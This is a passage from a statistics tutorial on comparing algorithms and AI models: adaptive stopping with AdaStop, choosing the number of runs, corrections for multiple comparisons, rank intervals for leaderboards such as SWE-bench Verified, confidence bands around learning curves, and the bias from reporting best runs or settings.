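Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on the SAC and TD3 scores from Colas and colleagues. With the settings above, it detected the difference 88% of the time and used 14.5 runs per algorithm on average. Welch's test with a fixed 30 runs has a power of 89%, if the column labels are corrected as before. **AdaStop achieved almost the same power with about half the runs.** With batches of four and at most 20 runs, it had a power of 82% and used 12 runs on average. Mathieu and colleagues compare this with 15 runs for a fixed-size test, but they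 took that number from the table with the swapped columns, so the real saving is probably larger.

AdaStop has several limitations:

- **The guarantee is for identical distributions.** The 5% limit holds exactly if the two algorithms have the same distribution of scores. For algorithms with equal means but different distributions, it holds only approximately, with many runs. In simulations with batches of five and at most 25 runs, the false positive rate reached 9.5% when one algorithm's scores formed two equal clusters. It reached about 20% when one algorithm did much better than usual in a tenth of its runs.
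- **Small designs can't detect anything early on.** With two batches of two runs, no result is extreme enough to stop after the first batch. Mathieu and colleagues recommend a maximum of at least 30 runs per algorithm, although the experiment will often stop much sooner.
- **Equal algorithms use the whole budget.** In the MuJoCo experiments, the comparisons that took all 30 runs were those in which AdaStop found no difference. The paper describes these algorithms as performing equally, but a claim of equality would need an equivalence margin. An optional rule for giving up early settled every comparison on one task after ten runs, but it has no proven guarantee yet.

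Stopping early also exaggerates the difference here, so the paper should state that the number of runs was adaptive. Mathieu's sequential intervals from the previous section allow a check after every score, but they need far more data.

### Estimating the number of runs in optimisation

Researchers who compare optimisers (programs that search for the lowest value of a function) often use the same number of runs, such as 15, 25, 30 or 50, for every problem. This wastes runs on problems where the results hardly vary and may provide too few on others. One recent method chooses the number during the experiment. After a few initial runs, it sets aside outliers and calculates the skewness of the remaining scores, which measures how lopsided they are. It adds runs until the skewness is close to zero. In large benchmarks this cut the total number of runs by about 50%, but in some cases the estimated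 number was 5 to 25% off, which the experimenter could discover only by completing all the runs.

In *Learning to Assess the Reliability of Number-of-Runs Estimation in Stochastic Optimization*, Gjorgjieva, Tuba and Eftimov (2026) tried to detect these errors in time. They used 132,000 runs, 50 for each of 11 optimisers on each of 240 problem instances. They trained a separate classifier for each combination of optimiser, outlier method and skewness threshold to predict from the early scores whether an estimate was reliable. Only 64 of the 132 combinations produced a useful classifier, meaning one that caught more than 80% of the unreliable estimates and still recognised the reliable ones reasonably well. The success rate ranged from eight of 12 combinations for four of the optimisers to one of 12 for another. They attribute the weak results mainly to having only 240 examples per combination.

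A more basic problem with using symmetry as a stopping rule is that symmetric scores can still vary so much that the mean is very uncertain. Skewness is also hard to estimate from a few runs. Even for normally distributed scores, its standard error is about 0.7 with ten runs and 0.3 with 50, but the method uses thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20, so a small sample can pass or fail by luck. The method may save time in very large benchmarks, but anyone who wants a stated precision or power should calculate the number of runs from the standard deviation.

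### When one run is enough

A single run can support some claims completely:

- **A result is possible.** If an AI system produces a mathematical proof and a proof-checking program accepts it, the system can produce that proof. More runs would not make this claim more certain.
- **A general claim is false.** One crash disproves the claim that a program never crashes.
- **The result cannot vary.** A deterministic sorting program makes the same number of comparisons every time it sorts the same list. Here it is better to test more lists than to repeat the run. Language models at a temperature of zero do not qualify, because their output can still change.
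- **The difference is huge and the spread is already known.** If many earlier runs have established the standard deviation, one new run of each algorithm is enough for a significant result when the gap exceeds 2.77 standard deviations.

A claim that a result is possible depends on checking the result reliably. A proof checker rarely accepts a wrong proof, but a language model that grades answers may accept a wrong one, and a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

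A single success is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. One success in one attempt gives a Wilson interval from 21% to 100%. If it was the only success in 40 attempts, the interval is 0.4% to 13%. The paper should therefore report the number of attempts, including the failed ones.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that running an algorithm, say, ten times and keeping the best score amounts to a different algorithm. Some researchers defend reporting the best of several runs on the grounds that a user could do the same, but ten runs of the original are only one run of this new algorithm, so estimating its average performance takes several sets of ten.

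One run per problem can also be enough when the claim concerns new problems, as the section on what counts as a run explains.

### When more runs are unaffordable

Training a large model even twice may be out of the question. The experimenter can then work backwards from the number of runs available to the differences they could reveal:

| Runs per algorithm | Smallest observed gap that is significant | True difference with an 80% chance of detection |
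|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

All the differences are in standard deviations and apply to independent runs with a two-sided threshold of 0.05.

Suppose that single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points and the experimenter can run each algorithm only three times. The true difference must then be about 12 points or more for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the researchers hope for a gain of 3 points, they are unlikely to detect it, and it is better to know this before starting. A paper that reports a non-significant result should state what difference the experiment could have detected.

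When the compute budget is small, pairing runs helps if the two algorithms share conditions that affect both. A faster version of the task may allow many more runs, although the conclusion then applies to that version. Giving the faster algorithm more runs can also help. If the two algorithms have equal variance, five runs of a slow algorithm and 50 of a fast baseline give a standard error of the difference 26% smaller than five runs of each, and about as small as nine of each. Further baseline runs would reduce it very little, because most of the remaining error comes from the five slow runs.

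If only one run is possible, researchers can report the score as the result of a single run, but they can't claim that the training method is better on average, even if the score is the highest on the leaderboard. Running a smaller model several times gives some idea of how much the score might vary between runs, but a larger model may not vary by the same amount.

Publishing the score of every run, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend, lets other researchers add their own runs under the same conditions. Several groups with three runs each may together have enough runs to support a conclusion that none could reach alone.

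## Comparing many algorithms, tasks and points on a curve

A test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive in about one of 20 comparisons between equally good algorithms. Most benchmark papers make many comparisons, because they run several algorithms on several tasks and often plot the scores throughout training. Some of the differences will be due to chance, and the largest of these are the most likely to attract attention.

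### Counting the comparisons

Ten algorithms make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at 0.05 would give 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false differences on average. The overlap rule has a false positive rate of 0.56% when there are many runs and the standard errors are equal, so it would give about 0.25.

| Algorithms | Pairs | False differences, tests at 0.05 | Chance of at least one | False differences, overlap rule | Chance of at least one |
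|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 29% | 0.06 | 4% |
| 10 | 45 | 2.25 | 63% | 0.25 | 15% |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 92% | 1.1 | 38% |

If the 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 90%. It is lower here because the pairs share algorithms, so false differences tend to come in groups. For example, an algorithm that had lucky runs may appear to beat three or four others at once.

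The **Bonferroni correction** divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, this gives 0.05 / 45 = 0.0011. The chance of finding any false difference is then at most 5%, even if the tests depend on one another. The matching interval for each difference has a confidence level of 99.89%, and with many runs its multiplier is 3.26 instead of 1.96.

The **Holm correction**, which Sture Holm published in 1979, gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences:

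1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / 45, the second with 0.05 / 44, the third with 0.05 / 43, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only the differences before it count as significant.

Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0010, 0.00113 and 0.0012. With Bonferroni, the first two differences are significant. With Holm, the third is also significant because its p-value is below its limit of 0.00116, but testing stops at the fourth, which is above its limit of 0.00119. Holm's limits can rise because, if the first two differences are real, only 43 pairs remain that could produce a false positive.

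Both corrections reduce power. To detect a true difference of one standard deviation 80% of the time, the formula from the previous section gives 16 runs per algorithm for a single comparison, 26 with a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, and 34 with a Bonferroni correction for 45.

Corrections also depend on accurate p-values far below 0.05, which small samples often cannot provide. With five runs per algorithm, the smallest possible two-sided p-value of a permutation test is 2/252, or 0.0079, so no pair could pass a limit of 0.0011. Passing it requires at least seven runs per algorithm. The bootstrap has the same problem, because with 10,000 resamples only five or six lie beyond each end of a 99.89% interval. *Position* compared eight algorithms on 14 tasks with bootstrap intervals and divided the allowed error by 8 × 14 = 112. Even so, when every task had equal weight, the intervals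 needed 50 to 100 seeds per task to reach the intended coverage.

**Planning a few comparisons in advance is often better than correcting for many.** A researcher who proposes a new algorithm rarely needs all 45 pairs. Comparing it with nine baselines takes nine tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0056, which is also the false positive rate of the overlap rule when standard errors are equal. A single comparison with the strongest known baseline needs no correction if the researcher names that baseline before the runs. Naming it afterwards because its gap was largest amounts to choosing from nine tests. The full correction suits a leaderboard, where a reader may be interested in any pair. AdaStop, which the previous section described for two algorithms, can also compare several algorithms while limiting the overall chance of declaring a false difference.

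Each added task also adds a comparison. Two equal algorithms tested on 26 Atari games would differ significantly on 1.3 games on average, and on at least one game in 74% of experiments. Significant gains on two of 26 games are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is better. Choosing one summary score across all the games in advance reduces the 26 comparisons to one.

A correction for multiple comparisons is unnecessary when the claim is that the data fail to separate algorithms, because it can only increase the number of unresolved pairs. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues did not correct their 15 comparisons of neighbouring models, which left 12 pairs unresolved.

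### Why overlap does not sort algorithms into groups

Overlapping intervals don't show that two algorithms perform equally. Suppose algorithms A, B and C have means of 70, 64 and 58, and each 95% interval extends five points either way. The intervals are 65 to 75, 59 to 69 and 53 to 63. A overlaps B and B overlaps C, so if overlap meant equality, A would equal C, but the intervals for A and C are separate.

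Direct tests give the same pattern. With many independent runs, the smallest significant difference here is 7.1 points, so only A and C differ significantly. These results are consistent because a non-significant difference does not show equality. B may be as good as A, as good as C, or in between.

Any division into separate groups therefore has to place B arbitrarily. A table that bolds every score whose interval overlaps the best one's would highlight A and B, although B does not differ significantly from C either. One alternative is to give algorithms a shared letter if they do not differ significantly, so that A gets "a", B "ab" and C "b".

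*Position* uses a similar count, the number of algorithms whose intervals overlap the leader's, to measure how well a benchmark identifies the best algorithm. Using more tasks reduced this number. Comparing more algorithms could make the leader harder to identify, unless it already had a close rival.

### Rank intervals

A **rank interval** gives the positions that an algorithm could plausibly hold on a leaderboard. A common way to calculate one is by resampling:

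1. Draw problems at random with replacement, using the same draw for every model.
2. Recalculate all the scores and rank the models.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. For each model, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its ranks.

Zhou and colleagues did this for their 16 language models, also resampling the runs within each problem. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rank interval from first to third and came first in 57% of the resamples. The second model, o4-mini, came first in 35%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, in 14th place, had an interval containing a single rank.

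Bootstrap rank intervals can miss the true ranks too often when models are equally good. If one of two equal models is two points ahead by luck, the resampled differences centre on that lead, so the order reverses too rarely. In the simulations of *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), the intervals had 98% coverage when no true scores were tied but only 66% when there were ties.

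Neuhof and Benjamini instead get an interval for each model's rank by counting test results. They test each model against every other and apply Holm's correction. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. If two of ten models are significantly better than model X and three are significantly worse, the interval for X's rank is 3 to 7. These intervals had 98% coverage even with ties.

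Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, also resample the problems but draw fewer than the benchmark contains, such as 268 at a time from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The scores then vary more, so a small lucky lead has less influence on the ranking. They prove that this works as the number of problems grows, but no rule for how many to draw is valid in general.

In Xu and colleagues' February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, which had 173 entries, two systems shared first place at 79.2%. Each had an 80% rank interval from 1 to 6. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also sort the entries into tiers by going down the leaderboard and adding systems to a tier as long as all the rank intervals in it share at least one position. The top tier contained 13 systems, and would have contained 24 with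 95% intervals.

Members of such a tier can still differ significantly. In the example with A, B and C, counting test results gives rank intervals of 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3. All three contain rank 2, so they would form one tier, even though A is significantly better than C. The intervals of the 13 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified share only rank 6 if the leaders' intervals end there and others begin there, so we can infer little from the tier about how its first and last members compare.

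Rank intervals can be marginal or simultaneous. A 95% **marginal** interval contains its own model's true rank in 95% of experiments, while 95% **simultaneous** intervals all contain their models' true ranks at once in 95% of experiments. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds both from intervals for the differences between models. With 16 models, the rank of one model depends on 15 differences and the whole leaderboard on 120. Marginal intervals are enough for a reader who was interested in a particular model from the start, but not for a claim about whichever model came first, because the reader picks that model after seeing the scores. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark in which 32 combinations of AI models continue illustrated and spoken stories, labels its rank intervals as marginal and separately applies Holm's correction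 across all 496 pairs.

The choice of unit matters as much for ranks as for scores. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, each asked with 100 versions of the prompt. Treating all 570,000 answers per model as independent gave the models clearly separate ranks. Treating the subjects as a sample of possible subjects made many intervals overlap, and three models could have ranked fourth.

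### Bands around learning curves

The shaded band around a learning curve is usually **pointwise**, meaning that at each training step it is an ordinary 95% interval for the mean at that step. A **simultaneous** band is wider and contains the whole true curve in 95% of experiments. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) warns that the chance of a pointwise band containing all the true values at once is unknown and usually much smaller than its stated level.

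*Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) studies experiments that alternate between two treatments. For effects over a horizon of only eight periods, pointwise 95% bands covered the whole curve about 63 to 68% of the time. Raising the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.75 brought that coverage to 95%.

That multiplier depends on how strongly neighbouring points are correlated, and a bootstrap can estimate it:

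1. Calculate the mean and standard error at every step.
2. Resample whole runs, so that each curve stays intact.
3. At every step, divide the change in the mean by the standard error, and record the largest absolute value on the curve.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the multiplier.

The result is a **sup-t band**. Like any bootstrap interval, it needs a fair number of runs. A Bonferroni band is simpler but wider. For a curve with 100 steps, its multiplier is about 3.9 with 30 runs and about 10 with five, so you can learn very little about an entire curve from five runs.

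**A gap at one step is weak evidence if the step was chosen after seeing the curves.** If a researcher tests the difference between two equally good algorithms at each step, and the differences behave like the eight-period curves above, about a third of experiments would show a significant difference at one or more steps. A gap over a long stretch is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a few lucky seeds can keep one algorithm ahead for most of training.

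It is safer to reduce each run to one number by a rule fixed in advance, then compare the two sets of numbers with Welch's test. The final score, averaged over the last training episodes or over a set of tests after training, measures what the algorithm eventually achieves. The average over the whole learning curve, which is proportional to the area under it, also reflects how fast the algorithm learns. Patterson and colleagues prefer this average when the agent's rewards during training matter. The two measures can rank the algorithms differently, so the paper should name one as the main result. If the question is where the curves differ, a simultaneous confidence band around the difference between them is the right tool.

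### The best run, the best checkpoint and the best setting

Reporting the highest of several scores makes an algorithm look better than it is. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. For an algorithm with a mean of 67 and a standard deviation of 6.9, the best of ten runs would average 77.6. Reporting the best of several checkpoints (copies of an agent saved during training) also inflates the score, but usually by less because the checkpoints come from the same run.

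The evaluation protocol can change which algorithm appears better. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published Atari 100k results for the algorithm CURL used the highest score from ten evaluations during training, while other papers reported the score at the end. When they evaluated the older algorithm DER in the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's reported results and appeared to be the better algorithm, the opposite of the published comparison.

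SUNRISE, another algorithm, had a different advantage, because its published results used the best of eight settings, chosen separately for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this for DER by using eight values of a dummy setting that changed nothing. This selection could explain much of SUNRISE's improvement over DER. The mean of three runs has a standard error of 0.58 standard deviations, and with identical settings the best of eight such means is on average 1.42 standard errors too high, or about 0.8 standard deviations. Averaging over 26 games does not cancel this, because the bias is upward in every game.

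A method can include picking the best checkpoint or setting, but the scores used to pick it can't also serve as the result. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying all the settings with a few runs each, then running the best one again with new seeds and reporting only the new runs. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting. Similarly, researchers can choose a checkpoint using one set of test episodes and report its score on another.

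The two-stage method throws away the runs from the first stage, and that stage may pick the wrong setting. The reported interval can then be narrow and correct for the chosen setting but lie below what the algorithm could achieve with the best one. To include this uncertainty, Patterson and colleagues suggest repeating the whole procedure, including tuning, and reporting how much the results vary. Few researchers have enough compute to do that for large models.

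Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons, because an algorithm with 100 settings to try has more chances of a good score than one with five. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) addresses this with tuning curves, which plot the best score so far against the number of settings tried. If F(y) is the chance that one random setting scores at most y, the chance that the best of k settings scores at most y is F(y)^k. A simultaneous confidence band for F therefore gives one for the entire tuning curve. In one of the paper's examples, one text classifier's curve overtook another's with one sample of 25 settings but never did with a different sample of 25.

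### Re-examining published claims

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues applied their methods to several well-known reinforcement-learning benchmarks, including the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that algorithms learn to move. They compared nine algorithms on six of its tasks. All but one of the algorithms had been reported to improve on at least one of the others. The 95% intervals of most algorithms overlapped heavily, and most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to beat. The researchers concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious.

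The **probability of improvement** is the chance that a random run of the new algorithm beats a random run of the old one, averaged over the tasks. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, it was only 50 to 70% for several published improvements and 40 to 50% for one.

These results were an important warning, but overlapping intervals are not enough to call the improvements "spurious", because they may still be real. The paper's appendix gives intervals for some differences on another benchmark, Atari 100k, with five runs per game. The interval for one algorithm's gain in median score over DER was 0.01 to 0.21, which excludes zero. For another pair it was −0.09 to 0.18, which includes zero, so either algorithm could be better. A reader should see the same calculation for the Control Suite before dismissing any particular claim.

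In the Procgen figures, a probability of improvement of 60% means that a single run of one algorithm has a 60% chance of beating a single run of the other, not that the claim of improvement has a 60% chance of being true. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this corresponds to a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations between the true means. An interval entirely above 50% is good evidence of an improvement, but an improvement of this size is small compared with the variation between runs.

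In their re-analysis, Xu and colleagues examine a similar question about language models. A leaderboard selects the highest of many noisy scores, so the winner's score tends to be too high, an effect known as the **winner's curse**. To estimate it, they measure how far the winner's score in a resample exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark, then scale the result to the full number of problems. The estimate was 0.9 percentage points for the leaders on SWE-bench Verified. Across 14 benchmarks it ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest value on a test of only 50 tasks.

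To check the method, they repeatedly split each benchmark in half, ranked the models on one half and scored the winner on the other. The winner's score on the first half was too high by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. The estimates are for new problems of the same kind and do not account for variation between repeated runs. The method can also overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

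The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of these increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still be real, because the 0.9-point estimate comes from a later version of the leaderboard and describes one score, not the gap between two. The median increase was 0.8 points, or four of the 500 problems. If a new leader and the old one disagreed on 15% of the problems, the paired standard error would be 1.7 points, and the interval for a 0.8-point difference would run from about −2.6 to 4.2 points.
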